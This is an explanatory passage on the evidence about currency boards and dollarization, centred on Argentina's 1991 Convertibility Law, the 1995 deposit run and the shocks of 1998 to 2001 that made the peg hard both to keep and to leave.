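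Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf reported in 1998 that their inflation result held even after they allowed for this. Bleaney and Francisco (2003), in *Exchange Rate Regimes and Inflation*, similarly found that currency boards and shared currencies reduced inflation and money growth in developing countries between 1984 and 2000. They found no sign that softer pegs imposed any discipline. Countries tended to adopt and keep soft pegs when inflation was already low, so their low inflation was largely a cause of the peg.

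A common way to correct for selection is to estimate how likely each country was to adopt the regime, based on traits such as size, openness to trade and location, and then compare adopters with non-adopters that were about equally likely to adopt it. This adjusts only for differences that appear in the data, so it can't account for a finance minister's determination or how tired voters are of inflation, which may matter most when a country gives up its power to print money.

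There are also few boards to compare. Of the 14 that Enoch and Gulde counted in 1998, six belonged to Eastern Caribbean islands that share one central bank, so there were only nine separate arrangements. The 14 had run for a combined 302 years. The five introduced in the 1990s, in Argentina, Bosnia, Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania, accounted for 18 of those years. These five were the most relevant to a finance minister considering a board to end high inflation in a mid-sized economy, but most of the record came from small islands, Djibouti, Brunei and Hong Kong. Enoch and Gulde warned that boards were still unproven in larger countries.

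### Inflation, growth and volatility in dollarized economies

Studies of official dollarization, like those of currency boards, find lower inflation, but they disagree with one another about growth. Edwards (2001), in *Dollarization and Economic Performance*, found that dollarized countries had significantly lower inflation and significantly slower growth than other countries. Their fiscal record was about the same, and they still had sudden reversals in their external accounts. External shocks reduced investment and growth more in Panama than in countries with their own currencies.

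Edwards returned to the question with a better method in Edwards and Magendzo (2006), *Strict Dollarization and Economic Performance*, which used data for 1970 to 1998 on 148 countries and territories, 16 of them dollarized. According to the 2003 version of the paper, they jointly estimated the probability of being dollarized and the outcomes of dollarization. With this correction, growth in dollarized countries was no longer statistically different from growth elsewhere, but volatility was significantly higher. Because the sample had so few dollarized economies, most of them tiny, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on growth.

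Ecuador and El Salvador adopted the dollar too late for that sample. *Strict Dollarization and Economic Performance Revisited* (Thornton and Vasilakis, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, extended the data to 191 economies between 1980 and 2021, 22 of them dollarized. Consumer price inflation was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower in dollarized economies than in similar non-dollarized economies matched to them. Growth per person was higher under dollarization in all the paper's estimates, by about 1.9 percentage points a year in a regression with control variables.

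The growth estimate is fragile. In the paper's unadjusted averages, dollarized economies grew more slowly than the others, at 1.5 percent a year against 1.9 percent, so the result depends on the adjustments. The regressions also compare each country with itself before and after dollarization. Panama has used the dollar since 1904 and most of the others adopted a foreign currency long before 1980, so the data don't cover the years before they switched. The estimate therefore depends on six economies that switched in or after 2000: Ecuador, El Salvador, Kosovo, Montenegro, Timor-Leste and Zimbabwe. Ecuador and Zimbabwe switched during severe crises, when almost any policy that restored order would have been followed by lower inflation and a recovery.

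Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. One regression puts the reduction in inflation after 2000 at 38 percentage points, although the highest inflation rate in the paper's data summary is below 25 percent. According to the text, growth has become steadier in dollarized economies since 2000, but the coefficient in the corresponding table is positive, which would mean growth became less steady. The direction of the inflation effect agrees with the other studies, but the paper is weak evidence that dollarization raises growth or makes it more stable.

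Thornton and Vasilakis also cite a 2023 review by Koráb, Fidrmuc and Dibooglu that pooled 43 studies and found lower inflation and slower, more volatile growth under dollarization. They object that nearly all of those studies covered countries where a foreign currency circulates alongside the national one. The objection is fair because such countries still have their own monetary policy, so the review provides little evidence about countries that have given theirs up.

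Selection is less of a worry in El Salvador, because its economy was stable when it adopted the dollar in 2001, after years of an unofficial peg. *Macroeconomic Effects of Dollarization in El Salvador* finds that inflation became lower and less variable, business cycles became milder and trend growth did not change. El Salvador's business cycle also became less correlated with the American one, although some economists had hoped that using the dollar would align a country's cycle with America's and so make American interest rates suit it better. The milder cycles contradict Edwards and Magendzo's finding of higher volatility, but evidence from one country cannot settle the matter.

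Thornton and Vasilakis, citing Levy Yeyati and Sturzenegger (2003), note that most dollarized economies adopted a foreign currency for historical and political reasons rather than after weighing costs and benefits. Their low inflation is therefore less likely to have come from governments that were already determined to achieve it. But a former dependency with a few tens of thousands of inhabitants is a poor comparison for a large country that gives up its currency in a crisis.

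### What savers and traders believed

Inflation records show what happened under a peg, while interest rates show what people thought might happen next. If everyone were certain that a peso would always be worth a dollar, the currency premium, the extra interest on peso deposits over dollar deposits, would be close to zero. If savers care only about the average return:

currency premium = chance of devaluation within a year × size of the devaluation

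Suppose savers think a devaluation would raise the price of dollars by 30 percent. A premium of 1.26 percentage points a year then implies they see about a 4 percent chance of devaluation in the coming year (1.26 ÷ 30), and a premium of 3.83 points implies about a 13 percent chance.

In *Pricing Currency Risk*, Schmukler and Servén (2002) calculated those two premiums as averages for one-month deposits in Argentina in calm and turbulent periods. For Hong Kong they used one-month forward contracts, in which two parties agree today on an exchange rate for a trade a month later.

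| Average currency premium, percentage points a year | Argentina (deposits) | Hong Kong (forwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm periods | 1.26 | About 0 |
| Turbulent periods | 3.83 | 3.01 |

Argentina's premium stayed above zero throughout Schmukler and Servén's sample period. It jumped during the Mexican, East Asian, Russian and Brazilian crises and when Argentine ministers resigned. Hong Kong's was sometimes slightly negative in calm periods. The table understates the difference between the two in a crisis because it uses deposit rates, which react less to news than other rates do. Argentina's forward premium averaged more than 8 points, although a few extreme spikes pulled the average up. Hong Kong's averaged 0.58.

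Schmukler and Servén also compared one-month and one-year premiums. The one-year premium was usually higher, which suggests that traders thought the peg was safe for the coming weeks but were less sure about later. In 1999 Domingo Cavallo, the former economy minister who had introduced convertibility, told the *Financial Times* that the peso would eventually float. The one-month premium hardly moved, while premiums for longer periods rose. In 2001 the order reversed, and at the peak Argentina's annualized one-month forward premium was 117 percentage points above the twelve-month premium. That gap is roughly 10 percent for a single month, so traders thought a devaluation might be very near.

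Hong Kong also had a reversal of this kind, of up to 18.5 points, during the first attack on its currency in the Asian crisis, but its peg survived. A high premium is evidence of doubt about a peg, but it does not reliably predict a collapse.

The law behind Argentina's exchange rate barely changed while the forward premium rose and fell, so traders must have been watching something else. Schmukler and Servén tested several possible explanations using daily data and found that the premium fell when the central bank's reserves rose relative to bank deposits. Because the law allowed part of the reserves to consist of the government's own dollar bonds, they also tested hard currency and bonds separately. Hard-currency reserves lowered the premium, but the bonds had no statistically detectable effect. The bonds counted as backing under the law, but they would lose value in the kind of crisis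 that reserves are meant for. When Schmukler and Servén added Argentina's credit rating to the regression, the effect of reserves became insignificant, probably because the rating agencies also looked at reserves.

### Reading the premium with care

The implied chances of 4 and 13 percent are probably too high, because the premium compensates risk-averse investors for uncertainty about the exchange rate as well as for the loss they expect on average. But investors demand this compensation only if they think the rate could change, so it still indicates incomplete trust in the peg. Trading costs and thin markets can also create a small gap between interest rates when nobody fears a devaluation. They could explain part of Argentina's premium in calm periods, but hardly its jumps in a crisis.

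The deposit figures are also too low if savers expect the government to convert dollar deposits into pesos by force. Savers then ask for more interest on dollar deposits too, so the gap between the two rates narrows even as they become more frightened. Schmukler and Servén mention this threat as one reason measures of the premium can differ. Forward contracts on the peso were settled in US dollars, mostly between large international banks, so the Argentine government could not easily rewrite them, which may help explain why the forward premium was so much higher.

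De la Torre and colleagues report that Argentines kept more than 90 percent of their demand deposits, the accounts used for everyday payments, in pesos during most of the 1990s. But they moved a growing share of their time deposits, which tie money up for longer, into dollars. This helps reconcile the premium with the confidence effect that Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf found, because a currency board can lead people to hold more local money for daily use even if they don't trust it with their savings.

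Savers who stayed in pesos turned out to have been paid too little for the risk. At the average deposit premium of 1.89 points a year, someone who held pesos instead of dollars for seven years would have earned about 14 percent more. But in early 2002 the government converted dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos to the dollar, which gave savers who had chosen dollars 40 percent more pesos than the old one-to-one peg, before any later adjustment for inflation.

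### Adding 2001 and 2002

Most of the favourable evidence on currency boards predates Argentina's collapse. In 2000 Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf called the historical record of boards "sterling", with virtually no involuntary exits. The exits were mainly political and usually uneventful. But they warned that leaving a modern board raised difficult questions that nobody had yet tested.

In their 2008 book, Wolf and colleagues still concluded that currency boards significantly reduce inflation compared with other regimes. But such comparisons commonly assign each year's inflation to the exchange rate regime in force that year. If a study does this, the price rises after Argentina ended convertibility count against the floating peso and do not affect the board's average, even though a country that adopts a board lives through both periods. If inflation is 3.5 percentage points lower for ten years,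 prices end up about 29 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. A single jump of about 41 percent on leaving the board would cancel the whole gain.

The case that currency boards raise growth weakened over time. In 1998 and 2000, Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf found higher growth under boards, though in 2000 they cautioned that it was also more volatile and might only be a rebound from depressed levels. By 2008 the claim was that boards do not seem to slow growth. Argentina's economy grew quickly until 1998 and then shrank in each of the next three years, so any sample ending in the late 1990s included its boom but not its slump.

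Wolf and colleagues also found that boards did not make countries markedly more vulnerable to crises, but there are too few cases to be confident about this. If the nine separate arrangements of 1998, one of which failed, are treated as a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from below 1 percent to 48 percent. Counting crises also treats mild and ruinous ones alike, whereas the main worry about hard pegs is the damage done when one breaks.

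The evidence from interest rates is harder to dismiss as hindsight. In a draft dated July 2001, when convertibility was still in force, Schmukler and Servén (2001) reported that the premium under the two boards was almost always positive and at times very large. Traders at the time could see Argentina's reserves as well as its convertibility law.

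## What did Argentina commit to in 1991, and what did it gain?

When Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989, inflation was running at 4,923 percent a year. At that rate, something that cost 100 australes, the currency of the time, would cost about 5,000 a year later. The central bank had about 500 million dollars of reserves left, and the government had stopped paying its foreign debt in 1988 (Carrera 2002, *Hard Peg and Monetary Unions. Main Lessons from the Argentine Experience*). The economy produced less in 1990 than in 1980.

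Argentina had two bouts of hyperinflation in 1989 and 1990, and two stabilization plans failed. The government had also frozen bank deposits in 1982 and 1989, and high inflation destroyed much of their value while they were frozen. It had so little reputation left that another promise of restraint would not have persuaded many people to hold australes. Domingo Cavallo, who became economy minister in early 1991, proposed a law that would fix the exchange rate and stop the central bank from printing money for the government. In a 1997 article quoted in La Mañana's *El contexto en marzo de 1991 cuando se aprobó la Ley 23.928*, Cavallo and Joaquín Cottani wrote that the decision came after 18 months of political hesitation. The failed plans had rebuilt some reserves and converted the government's domestic debt into dollars, which Carrera thinks made the new scheme possible.

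Argentina was a poor candidate for a dollar peg. The United States accounted for only about 15 percent of its trade, and the two countries' business cycles did not move closely together. De la Torre and colleagues write that everyone knew the peg was a poor fit for the country's trade, and that the government chose it anyway because hyperinflation had wrecked the currency and the banks.

### The Convertibility Law

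Congress passed *Ley 23.928, conocida como ley de Convertibilidad* (Congreso Nacional, 1991) on 27 March 1991. Its fourteen articles fill only a few pages.

Articles 1 to 3 set the parity. From 1 April 1991 the central bank had to sell a dollar to anyone who brought 10,000 australes, and to take those australes out of circulation. It could buy dollars at market prices, but the law did not require it to buy them at any set rate. The parity therefore capped the price of the dollar but left the local currency free to rise. De la Torre and colleagues recall Cavallo insisting that the law allowed the currency to leave the parity only by rising above it.

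Articles 4 to 6 required the central bank to hold freely available reserves of gold and foreign currency equal to at least 100 percent of the monetary base at all times, and barred creditors from seizing those reserves. But Article 4 let the bank invest reserves in Argentine or foreign government bonds payable in dollars or a similarly sound currency. These bonds counted at their market value.

Article 4 puts no limit on the share of reserves held in Argentine bonds. De la Torre and colleagues give the limit as one third. Hanke and Schuler (2002), in *What went wrong in Argentina?*, give a matching minimum of 66.6 percent for true foreign reserves, which the authorities later raised to 90 percent. Carrera puts the minimum at 80 percent.

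Suppose the monetary base is 10 billion pesos. With a one-third allowance, the central bank can back it with 6.67 billion dollars of foreign assets and 3.33 billion dollars of its own government's bonds. It can then create pesos and lend them to banks against such bonds, which a pure currency board cannot do. If investors fear a default and the bonds lose half their value, the backing falls to 8.33 billion dollars, or 83 percent of the base.

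Articles 7 to 10 banned indexation, the automatic adjustment of payments to past inflation. Where wages and rents rise each month by the previous month's inflation, prices keep climbing even after the government stops printing money. Under the new law, a person who owed a million australes settled the debt by paying that amount, whatever had happened to prices. The ban covered court judgments and collective wage agreements as well as private contracts. For contracts already in force, the law capped any adjustment for past inflation at the rise in the dollar's price plus 12 percent a year.

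Article 11 changed the civil code to treat a debt in foreign currency as a debt of money, which the borrower had to repay in the currency named in the contract. Lenders could no longer protect themselves with an inflation clause, but they could write the contract in dollars. Article 12 allowed the president to rename the currency, and in January 1992 one peso replaced 10,000 australes, which put the exchange rate at one peso to the dollar.

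Under Article 13, nobody could invoke previously acquired rights against the law. Congress overrode clauses in existing private contracts while making a promise about money, and a later Congress could use the same method. None of the fourteen articles provides for an exit in an emergency or requires a special majority for repeal. The ban on indexation outlasted the parity. Congress kept it in 2012 when it abolished the reserve requirement, according to a summary accompanying Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley 26739 y Decreto 462/2012* (2012).

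A new charter in 1992 made the central bank independent of the federal government and responsible for supervising the financial system.

### Was it a currency board?

Hanke (2008), in *Why Argentina did not have a currency board*, cites a survey by Schuler (2005) of 100 leading economists who had commented on Argentina's crisis. Of the 94 who mentioned convertibility, 91 called it a currency board. Hanke and Schuler, both longtime advocates of currency boards, say the 91 were wrong.

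Hanke and Schuler define an orthodox currency board as one that holds net reserves of 100 percent of its monetary liabilities or slightly more, all in foreign assets, and does not lend to banks or regulate them. Argentina's central bank lent to banks and regulated them, held domestic assets throughout, and had no upper limit on its reserves. During 2001 its foreign reserves ranged from 193 percent to 82 percent of its monetary liabilities.

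Hanke proposed a test using public data, which he calls reserve pass-through:

reserve pass-through = change in the monetary base ÷ change in net foreign reserves

When a currency board loses 1 billion dollars, it withdraws 1 billion pesos, so pass-through is 100 percent. If a central bank loses the same amount but lends 600 million new pesos to banks, the monetary base falls by 400 million and pass-through is 40 percent. If it lends 1.2 billion, the base rises by 200 million and pass-through is −20 percent. Argentina's yearly pass-through deviated widely from 100 percent. In another paper, Hanke found that the net domestic assets of Argentina's central bank were over six times as volatile as those of Chile's, which had a floating currency and an independent monetary policy.

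This is good evidence that the central bank used discretion, but the test exaggerates some swings. When reserves barely change over a year, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so if reserves rise by 50 million dollars and the base rises by 150 million pesos, the result is 300 percent. The definition is also strict. Hanke puts the historical ceiling on a board's reserves at about 110 percent of the base, but Estonia, which economists usually count as a currency board, averaged about 128 percent from 1993 to 2003, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004).

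The IMF Independent Evaluation Office takes a middle position. It calls the regime "currency-board-like" and lists two departures from the classical model: the domestic bonds in the backing, and the freedom to let the peso rise. Hanke used a similar term before the collapse. His *Argentina Is No Turkey* (2001) defended the "currency board-like arrangement" as having little in common with the ordinary pegs that had failed elsewhere. After the collapse, he stressed how much it differed from a true board, a distinction he had drawn well before then. He and Schuler criticized the system in 1991, and in 1993 Hanke, Schuler and Lars Jonung predicted that it would come to behave like an ordinary central bank.

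Whether convertibility was a currency board or a hybrid affects what its collapse proves. If it was a currency board, the collapse shows that the standard design can fail disastrously in a mid-sized economy. If it was a hybrid, defenders of currency boards can blame the discretion it left to officials. Hanke writes that more than 70 countries have had currency boards and that none ended in comparable chaos.

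His argument is strongest where officials used their leeway to weaken the rule, as they did in 2001. But an orthodox board would have had the same fixed rate and the same lack of cover for bank deposits, and it too would have rested on a law that Congress could change. Argentina's experience is therefore evidence about orthodox boards too, wherever the damage came from features the two designs share.

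### Inflation, growth and bank deposits

Prices slowed almost at once. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reports monthly inflation of 27 percent in February 1991 and 2.8 percent in May. Over a full year, the first rate would multiply prices by nearly 18, while the second would raise them by about 39 percent. The evaluation also gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Growth of output (%) | Inflation, December to December (%) | Reserves, excluding gold (billion dollars) |
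|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10.5 | 84.0 | 6.2 |
| 1992 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 10.2 |
| 1993 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 14.0 |
| 1994 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 1995 | −2.8 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 1996 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 18.3 |
| 1997 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 22.3 |
| 1998 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 24.8 |

Growth averaged nearly 6 percent a year. Carrera notes that it was unusual for output to rise from the start, since stopping inflation has often required a slump. Output rose partly because, under the currency board, the central bank issued pesos against the dollars that foreigners and returning Argentines brought in, which gave banks more to lend. Net capital inflows came to more than 100 billion dollars between 1992 and 1999.

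People also became willing to hold money again. In 1993 broad money, which includes bank deposits, grew by 55.9 percent while prices rose by 7.4 percent. The money people held therefore bought about 45 percent more at the end of the year than at the start. Bank deposits stood at 14.8 billion dollars, or 7 percent of output, when convertibility began, according to Carrera. By February 2001 they had reached 85.5 billion, or 32 percent. Lending also grew steeply, much of it in dollars.

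Convertibility does not explain all of this improvement. In the same years, the government sold state companies in oil, power and telecommunications, opened the country to trade and restructured its foreign debt. The economy was also recovering from a very low point, and capital was flowing to developing countries in general. De la Torre and colleagues, whose estimate of Argentine growth is slightly higher, compare 6.4 percent a year for 1991 to 1998 with a Latin American average of 3.7 percent. That 2.7-point difference is a better starting point for judging the regime than the full 6 percent, although it still includes the effects of the other reforms and the recovery. The evidence that the peg helped is stronger for inflation, because two plans without it had just failed. De la Torre and colleagues also think that low inflation made several of the other reforms politically possible.

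The gains did not reach everyone. Frenkel (2002), in *Argentina*, reports that unemployment rose from 6.3 percent in early 1991 to 14.7 percent in late 2000. By Carrera's figures, it had already reached 11.5 percent in 1994, after four years of fast growth. Frenkel attributes the rise largely to free trade combined with an expensive peso. Imports displaced local products, and firms replaced workers with machines because wages had risen sharply in dollars. Poverty at first fell from its level under hyperinflation, but incomes became more unequal from 1994. By Frenkel's figures, the richest tenth of households had 23.6 times the income of the poorest tenth in 1991 and 38 times in 2000.

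### The run of 1995

The peg survived a first attack in 1992. The central bank let reserves fall and interest rates rise, as the rules of a board require, and the pressure soon passed. A much worse attack came after Mexico devalued in December 1994 and investors began to pull money out of other Latin American countries. De la Torre and colleagues write that Argentine banks lost almost 20 percent of their deposits within a few weeks, while Carrera gives 18 percent over five months. Some banks lost more than half of their deposits.

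The authorities defended the parity by bending the rules around it. They halved the banks' reserve requirements, which released cash for withdrawals. The central bank also used the bond allowance to lend to banks, letting its reserves fall to about two thirds of the monetary base. The government had to change the central bank's charter to allow longer loans.

The government also cut its deficit by about 2 percent of output, shortly before a presidential election. It raised value-added tax from 18 to 21 percent and reduced public-sector wages. Foreign lenders, including the IMF, put together a support package. The peg held, but output fell by 2.8 percent in 1995 and unemployment reached 17.5 percent.

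Economists disagreed about whether bending the rules had helped. Carrera cites John Williamson, who argued in 1995 that the crisis ended only once the foreign money was agreed. Williamson thought it might have ended sooner if the authorities had let interest rates rise, as a currency board normally would, but he conceded that higher rates could have made the damage worse. Ricardo Caballero, writing in 2000, thought the authorities had used their limited freedom well. If Caballero was right, convertibility's unorthodox features helped it survive its hardest test before 2001.

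After the run, the authorities concluded that a country whose lender of last resort was so weak needed unusually strong banks. They tightened bank regulation, privatized many public banks and let weak ones merge or close. Banks had to hold large liquid reserves and meet capital requirements that were in some cases stricter than the international standard. One rule required more capital against loans with higher interest rates, because banks charge more for loans they consider riskier. The rule did not account for the risk of lending dollars to people who earned pesos.

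By 2000 foreign banks owned more than 70 percent of the banking system's assets, and many people expected the banks' head offices to rescue them in a crisis. In 1998 the World Bank ranked Argentina's bank regulation second among the countries it compared, behind Singapore and tied with Hong Kong. At the end of 2000 the central bank's reserves and the banks' liquid holdings abroad combined equaled about 39 percent of deposits. De la Torre and colleagues judge that the system could have survived losing about a third of its deposits, considerably more than it lost in 1995. These buffers were designed for a panic among depositors, and few people at the time considered what would happen if the government seized or rewrote bank contracts.

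### What survival did for the regime's reputation

IMF staff doubted convertibility at first. In July 1991 they warned that inflation would have to fall quickly and stay very low, or Argentine goods would become too expensive. Their first report clearly in favour of keeping the peg came in March 1995, during the crisis. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office explains that the staff were impressed by the government's willingness to raise taxes and cut wages just before an election, which Menem won.

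Investors grew more confident as well. From early 1996 to the third quarter of 1997, peso interest rates on domestic investments stayed less than 2 percentage points above dollar rates. In October 1998 the IMF's managing director shared the stage with Menem at the fund's annual meetings and called Argentina's recent record "exemplary". Several members of his staff later told the evaluators they had thought the praise unjustified. An internal IMF memorandum had questioned the peg in January 1996, and some members of the executive board occasionally raised the subject, but management and most of the board continued to support it.

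The events of 1995 justified some of this confidence, because they showed that the government would accept a recession to keep its promise and that depositors would come back if it did. But the test was short, and conditions soon turned favourable. The dollar was relatively weak in the mid-1990s, so the peso did not price Argentine exporters out of other markets. A trade agreement with Argentina's neighbours opened the Brazilian market further, and foreign capital soon returned. The episode therefore showed little about how the regime would cope with a strong dollar, a weak Brazil and several years without new capital.

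### Contracts and votes that depended on the parity

De la Torre and colleagues call convertibility a "master contract" because people made so many other agreements on the assumption that it would last. Families took out long-term dollar mortgages that they would repay from peso wages. The government let privatized utilities set their charges in dollars, which reassured foreign owners but also conceded that those owners did not fully trust the peso. It also recorded the public debts resulting from its pension reform in dollars.

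Each of these contracts made sense if the others held. A bank could safely lend dollars to a shopkeeper as long as the peso stayed at one dollar. Galiani, Heymann and Tommasi (2003) argue in *Great Expectations and Hard Times* that explaining the outcome requires asking what private individuals and policymakers expected, why they expected it and how their decisions interacted.

Many voters liked the parity for what it let them buy. Carrera describes how the expensive peso gave the middle class cheap imports, foreign holidays and long-term mortgages, which had been out of reach during three decades of high inflation. Middle-class voters were an important constituency for both major parties, the Peronists and the Radicals, and those with dollar mortgages had good reason to fear a devaluation. Opposition remained marginal for most of the decade and came mainly from people who associated convertibility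 with the unemployment and upheaval that followed privatization and deregulation.

The Radicals had been out of power since 1989. In the presidential election of 1999, with the economy in recession, they promised to keep the parity. Some major candidates suggested during the campaign that the regime might need to change, but the idea won little public support. Fernando de la Rúa, a Radical leading a coalition with a smaller centre-left party, won and took office on 10 December, committed to one peso per dollar.

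## Why did Argentina's commitment become harder both to keep and to leave?

By the time de la Rúa became president, Argentina had been in recession for more than a year. A cheaper peso would have helped exporters, but almost all of the government's debt was in foreign currency, and many firms and households that earned pesos owed dollars. Devaluation would have bankrupted many of them. If the government kept the exchange rate fixed, wages and prices had to fall instead, which also made the debts harder to repay.

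### The shocks of 1998 to 2000

Foreign lenders began to pull out of developing countries in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Russia produced less than 1 percent of world output and had few financial or trading ties with Latin America. Calvo, Izquierdo and Talvi (2003), in *Sudden Stops, the Real Exchange Rate, and Fiscal Sustainability*, suggest that the trouble spread through bond investors. Specialists in developing-country bonds buy them partly with borrowed money, so when some of their bonds lose value, they have to sell others to repay their lenders. Less informed investors see the sales but can't tell whether the specialists need cash or have bad news, so they sell as well.

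Economists call a large and unexpected cut in capital inflows a sudden stop. Inflows to the seven largest Latin American economies fell from 5.6 percent of output in the second quarter of 1998 to 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2001. After the Mexican crisis of 1994 and 1995, inflows had more than recovered within two years, so policymakers had some reason to expect a similar recovery.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office lists several other shocks from the same period. Prices of oil and other commodities fell, the dollar rose against the euro, and demand weakened in Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner. In January 1999 Brazil stopped defending its own currency, the real, and the price of a dollar in reals rose by 70 percent. The evaluation gives these figures for Argentina, in which the government balances include the provinces:

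| Year | Growth of output (%) | Inflation (%) | Government balance before interest (% of output) | Government balance after interest (% of output) | Public debt (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 37.7 |
| 1998 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −2.1 | 40.9 |
| 1999 | −3.4 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −4.2 | 47.6 |
| 2000 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −3.6 | 50.9 |
| 2001 | −4.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −6.2 | 62.2 |

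Output had already dropped by more than 3 percent in the second half of 1998, before Brazil devalued. It picked up in late 1999, when the government spent more ahead of the presidential election, and then fell again.

### A dollar peg in a country that traded elsewhere

If the dollar rose by 10 percent against every other currency, the peso would rise with it, making Argentine goods 10 percent more expensive relative to those of every country except the United States. The United States accounted for only about 15 percent of Argentina's trade, so the average rise, weighted by trade, would be 8.5 percent. For a country with the same peg that did half its trade with the United States, the average rise would be only 5 percent.

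Brazil's devaluation was a much larger shock. At unchanged domestic prices, Argentine products now cost Brazilian importers 70 percent more in reals, and Brazilian products cost Argentines 41 percent less in pesos. Rising prices in Brazil would narrow the gap over time, but Argentina had no quick way to narrow it itself.

Economists disagree about how overpriced Argentine goods were. Alberola, López and Servén report in *Tango with the Gringo* that the peso appreciated by 80 percent in real terms between 1990 and 2001. This figure exaggerates the problem because, as Frenkel notes, hyperinflation had made the currency unusually cheap in early 1990. Most of the rise also came before 1994. The evaluation office's index of the real exchange rate, which sets the 1990 average at 100, was 178 at the end of 1993, 171 at the end of 1998 and 185 at the end of 2000. The shocks of the late 1990s therefore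 raised the relative price of Argentine goods by only about 8 percent.

The sustainable price of Argentine goods had changed more. Alberola and colleagues define the equilibrium real exchange rate partly as the rate at which a sustainable inflow of capital covers any external deficit. When foreigners lend less, a country has to import less or export more, so the equilibrium price of its goods falls even if the actual price stays the same. De la Torre and colleagues cite an estimate by the World Bank economists Guillermo Perry and Luis Servén that the peso was overvalued by about 50 percent in 2000. On that estimate, a basket of Argentine goods that cost 150 dollars should have cost 100. Some economists denied that the peso was overvalued, but de la Torre and colleagues point out that widespread belief in an overvaluation would have been enough to make lenders hold back.

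The price had to fall so far partly because Argentina traded little. In *The Argentine Drama* (2003), J. Onno de Beaufort Wijnholds, who sat on the IMF's executive board from 1994 to 2002, considered this one of the country's main weaknesses. He put exports at 9 percent of output, compared with 19 percent in Latin America as a whole and 50 percent in emerging Asia. Suppose a country has to improve its external balance by 5 percent of output, half through more exports and half through fewer imports. Each has to change by a twentieth if exports and imports each equal 50 percent of output, but by a quarter if they each equal 10 percent, which takes a much larger change in prices.

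Calvo and colleagues calculated how large a change a sudden stop would require. In 1998 Argentina's exports, after interest and other net payments to foreigners, covered 66 percent of its imports. Foreign capital covered the other 34 percent. If that money stops, imports have to fall by 34 percent. The model assumes that at given prices people buy imports and purely local goods, such as haircuts and bus rides, in fixed proportions, so demand for local goods falls by 34 percent as well. To win the customers back, local goods have to become cheaper relative to imports:

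required rise in the relative price of imports = (1 − share of imports covered) ÷ price sensitivity of demand for local goods

With a sensitivity of 0.4, the price of imports relative to local goods has to rise by 0.34 ÷ 0.4, or 85 percent. This means local goods have to become 46 percent cheaper relative to imports, the figure Calvo and colleagues report. Chile covered 81 percent of its imports and needed a fall of only 32 percent. Calvo and colleagues used the lowest sensitivity in the literature, which gives large numbers, and treated the results mainly as a way to rank countries.

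Between 1998 and 2001, Chile's currency fell about 45 percent against the dollar in real terms. Argentina's peso, which was fixed to the dollar, fell around 14 percent in real terms because Argentine prices dropped slightly while American prices rose.

### How a fall in the peso enlarges debts

Suppose a country produces 100 billion pesos' worth of goods a year, all sold in pesos, and its government owes 50 billion dollars. At one peso to the dollar, the debt equals 50 percent of output. If the peso falls to 1.5 per dollar, the debt rises to 75 billion pesos, or 75 percent of output, even though the government has borrowed nothing more.

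Keeping the exchange rate does not prevent this rise in the debt ratio if home goods are overpriced by half. Prices then have to fall by a third, so the same output is worth 66.7 billion pesos, and the debt of 50 billion is again 75 percent of output. Devaluation raises the ratio in a day, while deflation raises it over many years, and the published figures look better in the meantime. De la Torre and colleagues report Perry and Servén's estimate that measuring Argentina's public debt at the equilibrium exchange rate would have added 24 percentage points of output in 2001, raising it from the official 62 percent to about 86 percent. To stay solvent, the government would have needed to improve its yearly budget balance before interest by about 2 percent of output more than the official figures implied.

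Calvo and colleagues compared five countries in 1998, working out what would happen to each one's public debt if traded goods became 50 percent more expensive relative to local ones. The foreign-currency shares below follow from the ratios they give:

| Country | Share of public debt in foreign currency | Public debt, % of output | After the price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 93% | 36.5 | 50.8 |
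| Brazil | 36% | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Chile | 43% | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| Colombia | 63% | 28.4 | 34.9 |
| Ecuador | 98% | 81.0 | 107.2 |

Brazil owed more than Argentina relative to its output, but mostly in its own currency. Chile owed a fair share of its debt in foreign currency, but it exported a lot, and those exports earned more in local money when its currency fell.

Argentina's external debt had climbed to about five times its yearly exports, and by 1999 interest on it took around 40 percent of export income. Argentine officials maintained to the end that their debt was no higher relative to output than that of many rich countries. De Beaufort Wijnholds thought the debt should be compared with exports instead, because a country earns the dollars to pay foreign creditors by exporting.

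The same effect applies to a firm, such as a bus company that takes in 100 million pesos a year, spends 70 million on wages and other running costs, and pays 25 million dollars a year on the loan it used to buy its buses. The table shows what happens if the peso is devalued but the company's fares and running costs stay the same in pesos, and what happens if the exchange rate stays fixed and they fall by a third.

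| Million pesos a year | Income less running costs | Loan payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Peso falls to 1.5 per dollar, loan in dollars | 30 | 37.5 | −7.5 |
| Peso falls to 1.5 per dollar, loan in pesos | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Fares and costs fall by a third, loan in either currency | 20 | 25 | −5 |

With a dollar loan, the company is 5 million dollars short either way, since 7.5 million pesos are worth 5 million dollars at the new rate. It avoids the shortfall only if the loan is in pesos and the peso is devalued, and then the lender loses because the pesos it gets back buy fewer dollars. De la Torre and colleagues examined the balance sheets of Argentine companies and found that firms that sold only at home relied on dollar debt even more than exporters did.

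One bus company in trouble can sell its buses or renegotiate its loan, but when every firm that sells locally is in trouble at once, buyers for their assets are hard to find and lenders can't tell which firms will recover. Calvo and colleagues expect banks to cut credit to the whole sector because its collateral has lost value, so the halt in foreign lending leads to a second one at home.

### The currency-growth-debt trap

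De la Torre and colleagues use the name "currency-growth-debt trap" for the situation that de la Rúa inherited. The currency was overvalued, growth was faltering and the debt was hard to service, and each problem made the others worse:

1. Overpriced goods cost firms sales, so output and employment fell.
2. The recession reduced tax revenue and output, so the debt ratio rose.
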